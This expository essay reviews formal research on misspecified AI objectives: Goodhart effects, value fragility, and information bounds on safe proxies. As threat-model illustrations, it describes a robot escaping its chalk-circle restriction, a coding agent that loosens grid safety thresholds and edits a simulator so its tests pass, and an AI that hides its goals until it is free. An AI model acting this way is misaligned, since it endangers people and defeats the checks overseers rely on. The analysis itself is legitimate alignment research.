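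An agent that learns creates a further difficulty, because the method works best when decline is gradual. One discovery could take the agent from (3.58, 3) straight to (4.25, 0), which would cost about 2.3 units before anyone saw a downward trend. (This too is an inference.)

Neth mentions that an agent's lack of control over the world might prevent proxy failure, since outside events could keep it from minimizing what its proxy omits, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. The agent's ignorance provides similar protection, but only until it learns more.

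### What a model of extinction risk must contain

Losing 1.75 units of happiness and beauty is much less severe than the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about most. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need before it could help evaluate the claim that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They call this the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* because it doesn't specify how much optimization would be needed or whether any real system could achieve it. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

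They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help to settle this argument, but it is useless if the Moon in it stands still. In the same way, Kovarik and colleagues take a typical argument for extinction and derive from each step something that a model must include:

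- People can't specify their values perfectly. In the model, concepts such as "human" or "harm" must therefore not be basic building blocks. A world where the agent chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm" teaches us nothing about this difficulty.
- A badly specified goal gives an agent reasons to take the world apart for resources. The model must therefore allow the agent to modify or dismantle almost anything. Many video games fail here because their scenery is inert.
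- Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone. The model must therefore include outcomes that represent human extinction. A racing game in which a boat can crash doesn't qualify.
- A powerful agent could get around any restrictions. The model must therefore allow at least one of four ways to do so: influencing other agents, making copies of itself, tampering with restrictions that are part of the world, or using something its designers didn't know about.

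To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or discover a trick that forces its overseer to withdraw the order.

They add that someone must have designed the model as an honest attempt to represent its subject. For example, chess is a good model of a game of chess, but only a metaphor for a medieval war. Rigorous proofs also require that experts be able to work out the agent's best strategy for each goal, which is the only condition the real world doesn't meet.

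The happiness example has the opposite strengths. Anyone with a calculator can find the agent's best strategy, but happiness and beauty are basic building blocks, no outcome represents extinction, and the agent can't tamper with the budget or the floors because they aren't part of its world. The recommender model has the same limitations. Neither gives much evidence for or against Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. (This comparison is an inference.)

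The models also represent learning only in a limited way. When we lowered the floor of beauty to −1, we chose what the agent would discover and calculated the consequences in advance. The robot's trick in the chalk circle is dangerous because its designers couldn't have chosen it or calculated its consequences beforehand.

Each condition makes a model harder to analyze, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets them all may be too complex for rigorous proofs. Experiments might require building the systems whose safety is in doubt. They conclude that the risk, if real, may be "invisible to existing scientific methods." They leave open whether the question can be divided into smaller parts that simpler models can handle. Neth's conditions give a usable answer to one such part, whether minimizing an omitted good leaves people worse off.

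## Agents that value every good but weigh or rank some outcomes wrongly

An agent can do harm even if its proxy includes everything people care about. It may trade one good against another at the wrong rate, or score almost every outcome correctly but badly overrate a few. Cross and colleagues study both kinds of error and ask how closely an agent's values must match human values to rule out disaster.

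In the model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes some test of closeness to the human one, then deploy it. After deployment, its optimization power k can grow without limit. The model's assumptions about the tests favor the researchers, because the tests give guarantees about the whole space of possible states, not just the cases someone thought to check.

### What counts as a catastrophe

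An *optimizer* in this model takes a value function, an initial probability distribution over states and a power k, and returns a new distribution. It has to meet three conditions:

- At k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
- The agent's expected score never falls as k grows.
- As k grows without limit, the agent becomes certain to end in a state that scores close to the maximum, and its expected score approaches the maximum too.

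The two halves of the last condition are equivalent if scores have an upper and a lower limit. Without limits, one half can hold without the other. For example, an agent could keep raising its expected score by taking smaller and smaller chances of larger and larger prizes, while almost always ending up in a worthless state.

Many rules meet these conditions. One is the *Boltzmann optimizer* from the first section, which weights states by e^(k × score). Another selects a single top-scoring state whenever k is above zero.

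A value function is *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility ends at or below η as k grows, for every optimizer and every initial distribution. It is *catastrophic* if true utility falls to that of the worst state. A value function that ruins the world under only some optimizers doesn't qualify.

### One wrong number at a railway junction

In the paper's example, two trains approach a junction and an agent controls two switches. People give a score of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only the second train turning, which causes a delay, and 0.4 to only the first train turning. If both trains turn, they crash, which people score at 0. The agent agrees with the first three scores but gives the crash a 1.

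The table shows what a Boltzmann optimizer does with these values if all four states start out equally likely. (The scores are the paper's, and the rest is an illustration.)

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Proxy score | True utility | True utility if the agent scored the crash correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
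| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The test in this setting allows the agent and the humans to disagree on at most a share β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people don't rate any state as perfect and don't rate all states equally, a catastrophic agent can pass the test exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states. When β is that large, the agent can give the worst state a perfect score and copy the human scores everywhere else. When β is smaller, the test allows no disagreement, so any agent that passes has the same values as the humans.

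So a test that allows any error also allows a fatal one. With four states, β has to be below 1/4. Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so with twenty switches β has to be below about one in a million.

The outlook improves if people rate many states as perfect. A catastrophic agent must then mark down every one of those states, or some optimizer could settle on one of them, and must also promote a bad state to the top. As long as people use at least three different scores, the required share of errors is

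(number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

For instance, if people rate 30 of 100 states as perfect, a catastrophic agent must get at least 31 wrong.

This is less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons that follow from the definitions. First, an agent that copies all 30 perfect scores and also gives the crash a 1 doesn't count as catastrophic, because the crash only ties for the top score. But an optimizer that breaks the tie in favor of the crash will still cause it, and a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities ends there one time in 31. Second, the result depends on scores stopping at 1. If the agent could give the crash a 1.1, that one error would make it catastrophic, however many perfect states there were.

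### A spike on the worst state

Real outcomes vary continuously, so the paper also describes a state as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions must be continuous, and each must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere to fix the scale. The agent may differ from the humans by more than α only on a share of states smaller than β, where a probability density determines how much each region counts. This test is more forgiving about small errors and can be as strict as we like about large ones.

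However small α and β are, and whatever the humans value, an agent can stay within both limits and still be catastrophic. To build such an agent, Cross and colleagues first flatten the human value function slightly at the top and bottom, so that the best states score a little less than 1. They then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and a thin dip to 0 somewhere else so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1. The flattening stays within the tolerance α, and making the spike and the dip thin enough keeps the share of large errors below β. The worst state is now the only one with a perfect score, so a strong enough optimizer ends up there.

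We can watch this happen in a one-dimensional world where true utility equals x. (The figures are an illustration.) Suppose the test sets α at 0.1 and β at 0.1%. An agent passes if it limits all scores to between 0.05 and 0.95, except for a spike within 0.0003 of x = 0 and an equally thin dip around x = 0.5. Let a Boltzmann optimizer start with all states equally likely:

- At k = 0, true utility is 0.50.
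- At k = 100, it is 0.96, and the agent has less than a 1% chance of being in the spike.
- At k = 200, it is 0.60.
- At k = 300, it is 0.01.

In this example, limiting the size of the agent's ordinary errors delays the fall much more than limiting the share of large ones. Making the test a hundred times stricter about the share of large errors raises the k at which the agent has even odds of being in the spike from 210 to about 310. Making it ten times stricter about the size of ordinary errors raises that k to about 2,100, because the best states then score much closer to the tip of the spike.

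Checking the worst state directly helps only a little. If researchers test only that state, the agent's spike can't be exactly there, but it can be at a neighboring state that is almost as bad.

The proof needs the spike to be very steep. If neither value function could change by more than 2 per unit of distance, a large error would have to spread over a wide region, and the test would detect it. In the one-dimensional example, no error could exceed 0.104. But as the number of dimensions grows, even a wide region takes up a tiny share of the space. In three dimensions the limit on errors is 0.5. In ten it is above 1, so it rules out no error, and a world described by the positions of its atoms has far more than ten dimensions. This calculation is also an illustration, and it measures distance by whichever coordinate changes most.

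### A restaurant that counts both meals and satisfaction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied agents that ignore some goods altogether, and Neth suggested that it is equally worth studying proxies that count every good but are simpler than true utility. In the paper's last setting, the agent's score rises with every attribute that people care about, but the score may trade one attribute for another at any exchange rate. Cross and colleagues call this score a *tradeoff proxy*.

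Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant. It has accurate data on how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are, and it wants to increase both. Better ingredients make customers happier but cost more, so the agent can serve fewer meals.

The *frontier* is the set of feasible states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For a bounded set of feasible states, the paper proves that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to the humans. An agent that wants more of everything will always end on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering another. And for any point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy scores that point highest.

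As an invented example, suppose meals m and satisfaction s each range from 0 to 10, with m² + s² at most 100, and true utility is m + 3s. True utility is highest at about m = 3.2 and s = 9.5, where it is 31.6.

| What the agent maximizes | Where it ends (m, s) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| m + 3s | (3.2, 9.5) | 31.6 |
| m + s | (7.1, 7.1) | 28.3 |
| 3m + s | (9.5, 3.2) | 19.0 |
| m + s²/40 | (10, 0) | 10 |

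The last agent values satisfaction and would please customers more if it could do so without serving fewer meals. But when satisfaction is low, a little more of it hardly changes the score, so the agent gives it all up. No tradeoff proxy could lead to an outcome worth less than 10 here. Closing the restaurant would be worth 0, but a closed restaurant isn't on the frontier.

Wanting all the right things is therefore a weak guarantee, because a weight of one in a million also counts as wanting. If the weights are nearly right, the guarantee is much better. Suppose true utility is a weighted sum of goods that can't be negative, and the agent has each weight correct to within a factor of 1.1. The agent will then get at least 1/1.21, or 83%, of the best possible true utility, whatever the shape of the feasible set. (This bound follows from the definitions and isn't in the paper.)

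The harm a tradeoff proxy does also depends on the shape of the feasible set. If the restaurant could reach 10 on both meals and satisfaction, the frontier would be a single point and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it. At the other extreme, suppose the restaurant must spend a fixed budget so that m + s is exactly 10. Every state is then on the frontier, including the one people like least, so an agent that prefers meals brings about the worst state. The general condition for such a total catastrophe is that some state is neither better nor worse than any other in all respects. Cross and colleagues consider sets with such a state unnatural, and sets where tradeoff proxies do no harm equally unnatural.

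An agent with the wrong weights can also become more harmful by learning. Suppose the restaurant agent that maximizes 3m + s knows only recipes that keep satisfaction at 6 or above. It chooses (8, 6), which is worth 26. Once it learns how to cook more cheaply, it moves to (9.5, 3.2), and true utility falls to 19. (This too is an illustration.)

### Existing and being likely

These theorems show that bad proxies can pass a test, but not that training would produce such a proxy. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

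Even the junction example shows the size of the gap. In an invented error model, the agent gets one of the four scores wrong. Each score is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the wrong score is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent still sends both trains straight on 75% of the time. It causes the shorter delay 20% of the time, the longer one 2.5% of the time, and a crash only 2.5% of the time.

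To get from the existence of such value functions to their probability, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Machine-learning models seem biased toward simple functions, so Cross and colleagues consider a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to functions that a shorter computer program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for one particular spiked function, that function would be among the simplest. To apply the prior, we would need to know which "language" a training process uses, and no one has worked that out.

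Given these results, a developer cannot rule out a disaster by showing in tests that an agent's values agree with ours on 99.99% of outcomes, or on any higher percentage short of 100%. The developer also needs a reason to think the remaining errors are small or harmless, such as knowledge of how the agent acquired its values.

### If the agent doesn't know about the spike

Optimization power in this model acts on every state. The initial distribution must give each state some probability, so the agent always knows the crash is possible, though it is slow to favor it. If we relax that requirement, an agent that is ignorant of the crash can give it zero initial probability. The Boltzmann optimizer multiplies initial probabilities, so the crash's probability stays at zero and people are completely protected from it.

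Suppose the junction agent has no idea that it can turn both trains at once. However large k becomes, it sends both straight on, and true utility is 0.9. Now it reads a wiring diagram, and the crash gets an initial probability of one in a million, with the other three states sharing the rest equally. What happens next depends on k. (These figures are an illustration.)

| Power k | Chance of a crash before | Chance of a crash after |
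|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0% | 6% |
| 127 | 0% | 50% |
| 200 | 0% | 99.9% |

The diagram makes almost no difference to the weak agent but determines the outcome for the strong one. Neither power nor knowledge alone is enough to cause the crash.

The theorems still apply to a partly ignorant agent if we count only the states it can reach. If its one bad error concerns only states it can't reach, it behaves exactly like an agent with perfect values, so observing its behavior would not reveal the error. A test that covered every reachable state would have to be extended after each discovery to cover the states that had become reachable.

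An agent that learns only by trial and error may stay ignorant for a long time. In the one-dimensional example, the spike covers 0.03% of the states, so random guessing would take about 3,300 tries on average to hit it. Improving plans in small steps doesn't help until the agent reaches the spike's narrow base, because only there does its score slope toward the spike. But even a tiny region can be easy to find for an agent that understands the system, just as an agent with the wiring diagram doesn't have to try every combination of switches.

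### The case for fragility

The dispute over how much a slight error in values matters predates these theorems. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, gives a more general version, in which extreme optimization tends to turn small differences between value systems into important differences in outcomes.

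Yudkowsky supports the claim with minds that share nearly all of our values but lack one:

- A mind without our dislike of repetition finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.
- A mind that cares about everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

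He claims only that more than one omission would be ruinous on its own, not that every omission would. He would welcome a strange future, such as a galaxy full of creatures whose pleasures we couldn't understand, but he expects a future cut off from human values to be dull.

These are all examples of omitted attributes, and leaving out a value isn't always ruinous, because people may still get a good that nobody is trying to produce. In the discussion of the forum post *On the fragility of values*, someone points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. Similarly, an agent that doesn't value novelty might still seek new experiences to find better ones.

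In answer to the point about novelty, Yudkowsky writes that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient and then keep repeating the best option they had found. For example, if there were a hundred possible experiences and a million days to fill, an agent could try each experience once and still spend 99.99% of its days on its favorite. While it doesn't know which experience is best, it has a reason to act as if it valued variety, but that reason disappears as it learns.

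### The case against

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that leaving out a whole value is the wrong kind of error to worry about. If human values are fragile because losing one ruins the result, then human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A person who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose. But systems that learn from large amounts of data make different kinds of mistakes. Almost all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo.

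Grace also doubts that human values are a single point that an AI system has to hit. People would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell within this range, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one under the control of some other person. She admits that this could still be a great loss to someone whose values differ from that person's. For her, the question is how close an AI system's values need to be to human values, and nobody knows the answer.

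Nothing in the theorems requires the imperfect value function to belong to a machine. If we take one person's values as the true ones and a neighbor's as the proxy, the neighbor could fail the same tests. Either we should be nearly as worried about giving unlimited power to a well-meaning neighbor, or people's values are close in some way that the tests don't measure. (This is an inference.)

The post on the fragility of values illustrates what that closeness might look like with an agent that maximizes U + W, where U is the right utility function and W is a wrong one. If W varies only slightly between outcomes, the world will be good, for the same reason that a proxy with only small errors is safe. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely, but fragile when people first try to define them.

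Much of the disagreement is thus about what "slightly" means. An agent is safe if all its scores are a little off or all its weights are nearly right, but it may not be if its scores are perfect except on one state in a million. Grace writes that she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and asks whether an AI system that valued satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy" would really be a disaster. The bound on weights supports her, and the junction is a counterexample only if rating one crash as perfect counts as a slight difference.

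Which kind of error results from training is an empirical question. Grace expects the learned values to be close to the intended ones, and to get closer with more data. The one large exception she makes is that training might accidentally produce a system that has quite different goals and pretends to share ours until it is free to act. Its values could then be arbitrarily far from the intended ones, and the evidence from faces wouldn't apply.

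### Drawing a face and searching for the best one

Even without deception, the comparison with faces has a weakness. An image generator has learned what photographs of faces are like and produces another one, rather than looking for the most facelike image possible. An agent that maximizes its values does something closer to searching all possible images for the one that a learned face classifier scores highest. Such searches often end in noisy patterns that no person would recognize as a face, because the classifier learned to tell ordinary images apart and its scores are unreliable for images unlike any it has seen.

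Normal-looking portraits therefore show that a system can learn what is typical, including all the features a person might forget to list, but not that it learns to rate the right outcomes highest. The generator draws from its initial distribution, which is k = 0 in Cross and colleagues' terms. A spike on a rare state has almost no effect there, but Yudkowsky's argument is about very large k.

A defender of Grace's view can answer that designers don't have to build a maximizer. A system could plan much as an image generator draws, by considering courses of action that people might plausibly take and moderately favoring those it scores higher. In an illustrative calculation with k = 10, the junction agent that has read the wiring diagram has about a seven in a million chance of causing a crash, and its expected true utility is already 0.87 out of a possible 0.90. Cross and colleagues favor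 designs that limit optimization in this way, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options.

However, plausible plans tend to bring ordinary results. Someone who wants a better essay than any person has written, or a cure that no one has found, needs an atypical result and so has a reason to increase k. In the junction example, the agent can gain the last 0.03 of true utility only by optimizing harder.

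Grace thinks commercial pressure both encourages and limits maximization, because users want systems that pursue objectives without supervision but don't want side effects that outweigh the benefits. She expects the market to settle well short of full maximization, though probably closer to it than would be best for society, because some side effects affect people other than the users.

Grace describes one kind of system at the safe end of the range, built from a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without comparing possible futures. Since no process optimizes its behavior for tidiness, she wouldn't expect it to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house. Even if it held a detailed map of the building, including the boiler, it would not use the map to make new plans.

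## A coding agent that learns its environment

Grace's tidying system could hold a detailed map of a building without ever using it to make a new plan. Marklund and colleagues study the opposite extreme, an agent that learns everything about its environment and then carries out whichever plan best serves its proxy. Cross and colleagues proved that a disastrous value function can pass a strict test, but not that most functions that pass are disastrous. Marklund and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in their model, virtually any proxy leads to catastrophe unless it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

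### First the proxy, then the knowledge

The running example is a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An *outcome* is the whole sequence of requests, incoming data and logs that follows after the agent starts work. A *policy* is a complete plan for updating the code, running tests and responding to whatever comes in. The *environment* gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. True utility assigns every outcome a score between −1 and 1.

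Things happen in a fixed order:

1. The designer supplies the proxy. It may be hand-written code, a reward model trained on human ratings, a set of written principles, or a mixture.
2. The agent learns the environment.
3. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score, and an outcome follows.

Being capable here means knowing the environment. Before step 2, the agent doesn't know where any policy leads. Afterwards, it knows the exact odds of each policy's outcomes and always finds the best policy for its proxy. The main theorem compares only these two extremes and doesn't cover the cases in between.

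### Knowing nothing and wanting the wrong thing

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true utility a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or what people want. They think of it as the designer's position before deploying any AI. The *primordial value* is the best expected true utility an agent can achieve if it knows the environment completely but pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences, such as the output of an untrained neural network.

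In the following example, which uses invented figures, an agent that knows far more usually does much worse. Suppose only 1% of the outcomes an agent could bring about are safe, and that safe outcomes are worth 1 and the rest 0. Suppose also that 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, because most of what an ignorant agent might try changes very little. An agent that picks a policy blindly gets 0.9 on average. An agent that knows how to bring about any of these outcomes, and chooses among them by a score unrelated to safety, gets 0.01 on average.

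Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it does nothing, the utility company carries on as before. If it acts at random, it may cause a few minor problems, but even getting a code change accepted would take considerable skill. Suppose instead that the agent is highly capable, and its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

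Their claim that the danger comes from competence depends on a gap between the two baselines, which their theorems assume but don't prove. The gap is plausible for a power grid where engineers review every change. It is less plausible for a car at highway speed, where an agent that knows nothing about driving can kill people within seconds. (This is an inference.)

The closest thing to a published reply so far appears to be a follow-up by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which replaces both baselines. The new upper baseline, *baseline value*, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent, so it no longer matters whether random behavior is harmless. The new lower baseline, *orthogonal value*, is the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible description.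 For example, the world might jump to a random state at every step, or stay forever in one easily described state.

How catastrophic an agent's result is depends on where it falls between baseline value and orthogonal value. If baseline value is 0.8 and orthogonal value is 0 (invented figures), an agent that brings the world to 0.6 has removed a quarter of what made the world good for people. A robot that knocks over a vase also does harm, but it removes a negligible share.

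The follow-up also gives three reasons why the present world suits us much better than a random one would. People have worked to improve it, they are still doing so, and evolution fitted human preferences to conditions on Earth. For example, we want oxygen and the air contains it, although nobody chose the oxygen level. These reasons support the assumption of a gap, at least for agents that could rearrange the world on a large scale.

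### How much a safe proxy must contain

The original paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines. Theorem 1 gives the least information about true utility that a proxy must contain for the agent to reach this threshold:

information in the proxy ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold ‖ baseline term)

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might turn out to face. The theorem uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The *baseline term* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true utility that an agent gets by pursuing an unrelated goal. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two yes-or-no events with probabilities p and q:

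D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p ‖ q) measures, in bits, how far a success rate of p is from a success rate of q. If 1% of outcomes are safe, picking a safe outcome every time takes D(1 ‖ 0.01) = log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Picking a safe outcome half the time takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits.

The designer has to supply this information. If the agent builds its proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, that message must have at least as many bits as the theorem requires. Letting the length vary reduces this requirement by only about 23 bits out of 2.3 million.

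Attainability multiplies the knowledge the proxy must contain, because any one safe outcome may be impossible in the environment the agent faces. The proxy must also cover the next-best option, and the one after that, which Marklund and colleagues compare to a contingency plan. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent must go through about a million safe outcomes on average before it finds one it can bring about.

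The paper first proves the result for a toy problem in which every policy leads to one definite outcome. Each outcome has a small probability of being safe, here 1%, and a probability of 1/L of being attainable.

1. Deal the outcomes at random into L piles, draw one pile at random, and make only its outcomes attainable. Each outcome then has the required one-in-L chance.
2. The agent knows which pile came up and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.
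3. The designer doesn't know which pile will come up, so the proxy has to work for all of them. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the top-scoring outcomes of the L piles must be safe half the time on average.
4. Without any information, the top-scoring outcome in a pile is safe 1% of the time. Raising that chance to v takes at least D(v ‖ 0.01) bits about that pile.
5. Information about one pile reveals nothing about the others, so the costs add up. Because D is convex, the total is lowest when every pile has the same chance, 0.5. The proxy therefore needs at least L × D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) bits.

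The general proof needs two more ideas. The first is to replace the proxy with the best possible estimate of true utility based on it. This adds no information and never lowers the agent's expected true utility, so a bound for these improved proxies covers all the others. The second is that the agent can't reliably bring about any particular outcome. If it can't achieve any outcome with probability above one in a million, its expected true utility is at most the mean true utility of the million outcomes that the improved proxy ranks highest. For the agent to do well, those outcomes must be good on average, and ranking such outcomes highest takes information about true utility.

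### Kilobytes or terabytes

We can put figures into the formula. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the divergence is 2.33 bits, and the minimum depends only on attainability. (The calculations are an illustration.)

| Attainability | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 291 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

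At one in a million, the proxy must contain about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. A reward model with nine billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 18 gigabytes, so it could store enough for the first three rows but not for the last.

The information has to come from somewhere before it can be stored. A person who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million choices. But developers don't rely on such choices alone. They usually start from a model trained on a huge amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want.

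Marklund and colleagues arrive at a much larger figure. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which they call prohibitive. But the divergence measures how hard it is to pick out *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one in a hundred is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to identify one, even if describing it in full takes a terabyte.

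Rarity alone raises the bound slowly. At one-in-a-million attainability, lowering the baseline term from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the bound from 291 kilobytes to only about 21 megabytes. For the divergence to reach a terabyte, the baseline term would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

Safe outcomes could be that rare. Imagine a log with 16 trillion entries in which each entry is equally likely to be acceptable or not, and a single bad entry ruins the outcome. The share of safe logs is then one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. If the same short rule determines whether each entry is acceptable, though, a designer can describe all the safe logs in a sentence. Safe outcomes are extremely rare here because they follow a pattern, and the theorem rules out such patterns by assuming that the true utility of one outcome reveals nothing about that of any other. (This is an inference.)

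### Outcomes that resemble one another

Marklund and colleagues recognize that assuming outcomes are independent is a limitation. In Theorem 2, they sort outcomes into known groups that are independent of one another, with all outcomes in a group having the same true utility. A designer who describes one outcome therefore describes its whole group. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance that an agent can bring about at least one outcome in a group.

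The paper argues that grouping similar outcomes hardly helps. If every policy has one definite result and similar outcomes are always attainable together or not at all, a group is no more attainable than one of its members. The proxy would still need to cover millions or billions of groups.

The argument depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A group of 1,000 outcomes then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an attainable one, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. For a group of a million outcomes, the chance is 63%, and the minimum falls to less than 4 bits.

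For a power grid, the second assumption often seems closer to the truth. Tomorrow's exact log depends on the weather and on when people switch on their kettles, so an agent can hardly ever bring about one particular log. But it can nearly always bring about some log in which the lights stay on and the safety thresholds don't change. (The comparison and its figures are an inference.)

Specifying a safe proxy may still be hard. People's judgments about familiar outcomes carry over well to similar ones, but an agent that knows its environment thoroughly can find kinds of outcome that nobody has judged. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually patch a proxy against any failure someone has identified. A rule against editing the simulator would stop one trick, but there may be too many tricks to list in advance. The main open question about the theorem is whether real preferences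 generalize to the unlisted tricks. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

### What the environment reveals about people

The assumption that the proxy stays fixed matters even more than independence between outcomes.

Consider an agent that cares about true utility itself and treats both the proxy and the environment as evidence about it. By Good's theorem, such an agent would never expect to do worse than the contemporary value, which it could get by ignoring the evidence. Catastrophe in this model requires an agent that overlooks what its environment reveals about people's preferences. (This and the next two paragraphs are inferences.)

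The toy problem contains this kind of evidence. It pairs the nth safe policy with the nth safe attainable outcome, and does the same for unsafe ones. Because 90% of policies but only 1% of outcomes are safe, a safe policy around 100th on the list leads to roughly the 9,000th attainable outcome, while an unsafe policy around the same place leads to roughly the 10th. An agent that understood the setup could tell safe policies from unsafe ones without help from the designer. The agent in the theorem has this information but doesn't use it, because its proxy is fixed.

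Similarly, engineers installed the power grid's protective shutdowns for a reason, so the shutdowns are evidence that people want to avoid what they prevent. To draw this conclusion, an agent would still need sensible starting beliefs about what people might want, and writing those down may be as hard as writing a good proxy.

The bound also depends on what the designer knows, because attainability is an average over the environments that seem possible when the designer writes the proxy. If a designer in the toy problem could narrow a million piles down to a thousand, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. The bound is therefore highest when the agent will learn much that its designer doesn't know.

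Finally, the theorem covers only *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A *deontological* objective scores the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A designer could also forbid the grid agent from changing the safety thresholds, whatever the benefit. Marklund and colleagues focus on consequentialist objectives because they think the promise of very capable AI lies there. For example, nobody knows how to cure cancer, so a designer can't train an agent to imitate a cure but can still reward it for finding one.

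They write that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". That seems too broad. When a reward model rates a chatbot's answer before anyone has acted on it, it scores what the system did and not what happened next. The theorem is a better fit for agents that developers reward for long-run results, such as fewer outages. (This assessment is an inference.)

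### Limiting what the agent learns

Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities to make it safer when the designer can't supply enough information. They start with a uniform distribution over the policies that are best for an agent that knows nothing. The agent may move away from this base distribution to raise its proxy score, but it incurs a penalty for diverging. The result is a Boltzmann optimizer over policies, with an optimization pressure λ in place of the power k. The agent chooses only among the policies in the base distribution, however large λ becomes.

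Theorem 3, called *Goldilocks' Law*, shows that even a small amount of information can be useful. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that much information, and some pressure λ, with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires that the sets of policies and outcomes be finite, and that there be some chance that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, differ in how good they really are.

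To prove this, they build the proxy by multiplying true utility by a small number η and adding independent random noise. A smaller η means less information. At λ = 0, true utility rises with λ at a rate of

η × (average variance of true utility among the base policies)

This is positive whenever the base policies differ. The noise doesn't affect the rate because it is as likely to favor a bad policy as a good one. So a little pressure helps on average.

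An example shows the whole curve. Suppose half the base policies are worth 0.4 and the other half 0.6, and the proxy scores them correctly. One policy in a million is worth 0, but the proxy gives it a 1. The last column of the table is the divergence from the base distribution. (The figures are invented.)

| Pressure λ | Proxy score | True utility | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
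| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 18.6 |

The agent needs less than one bit to get nearly all the available benefit, because it only has to tell the better half of the policies from the worse half. Causing ruin takes almost twenty bits, because the agent has to single out one policy in a million.

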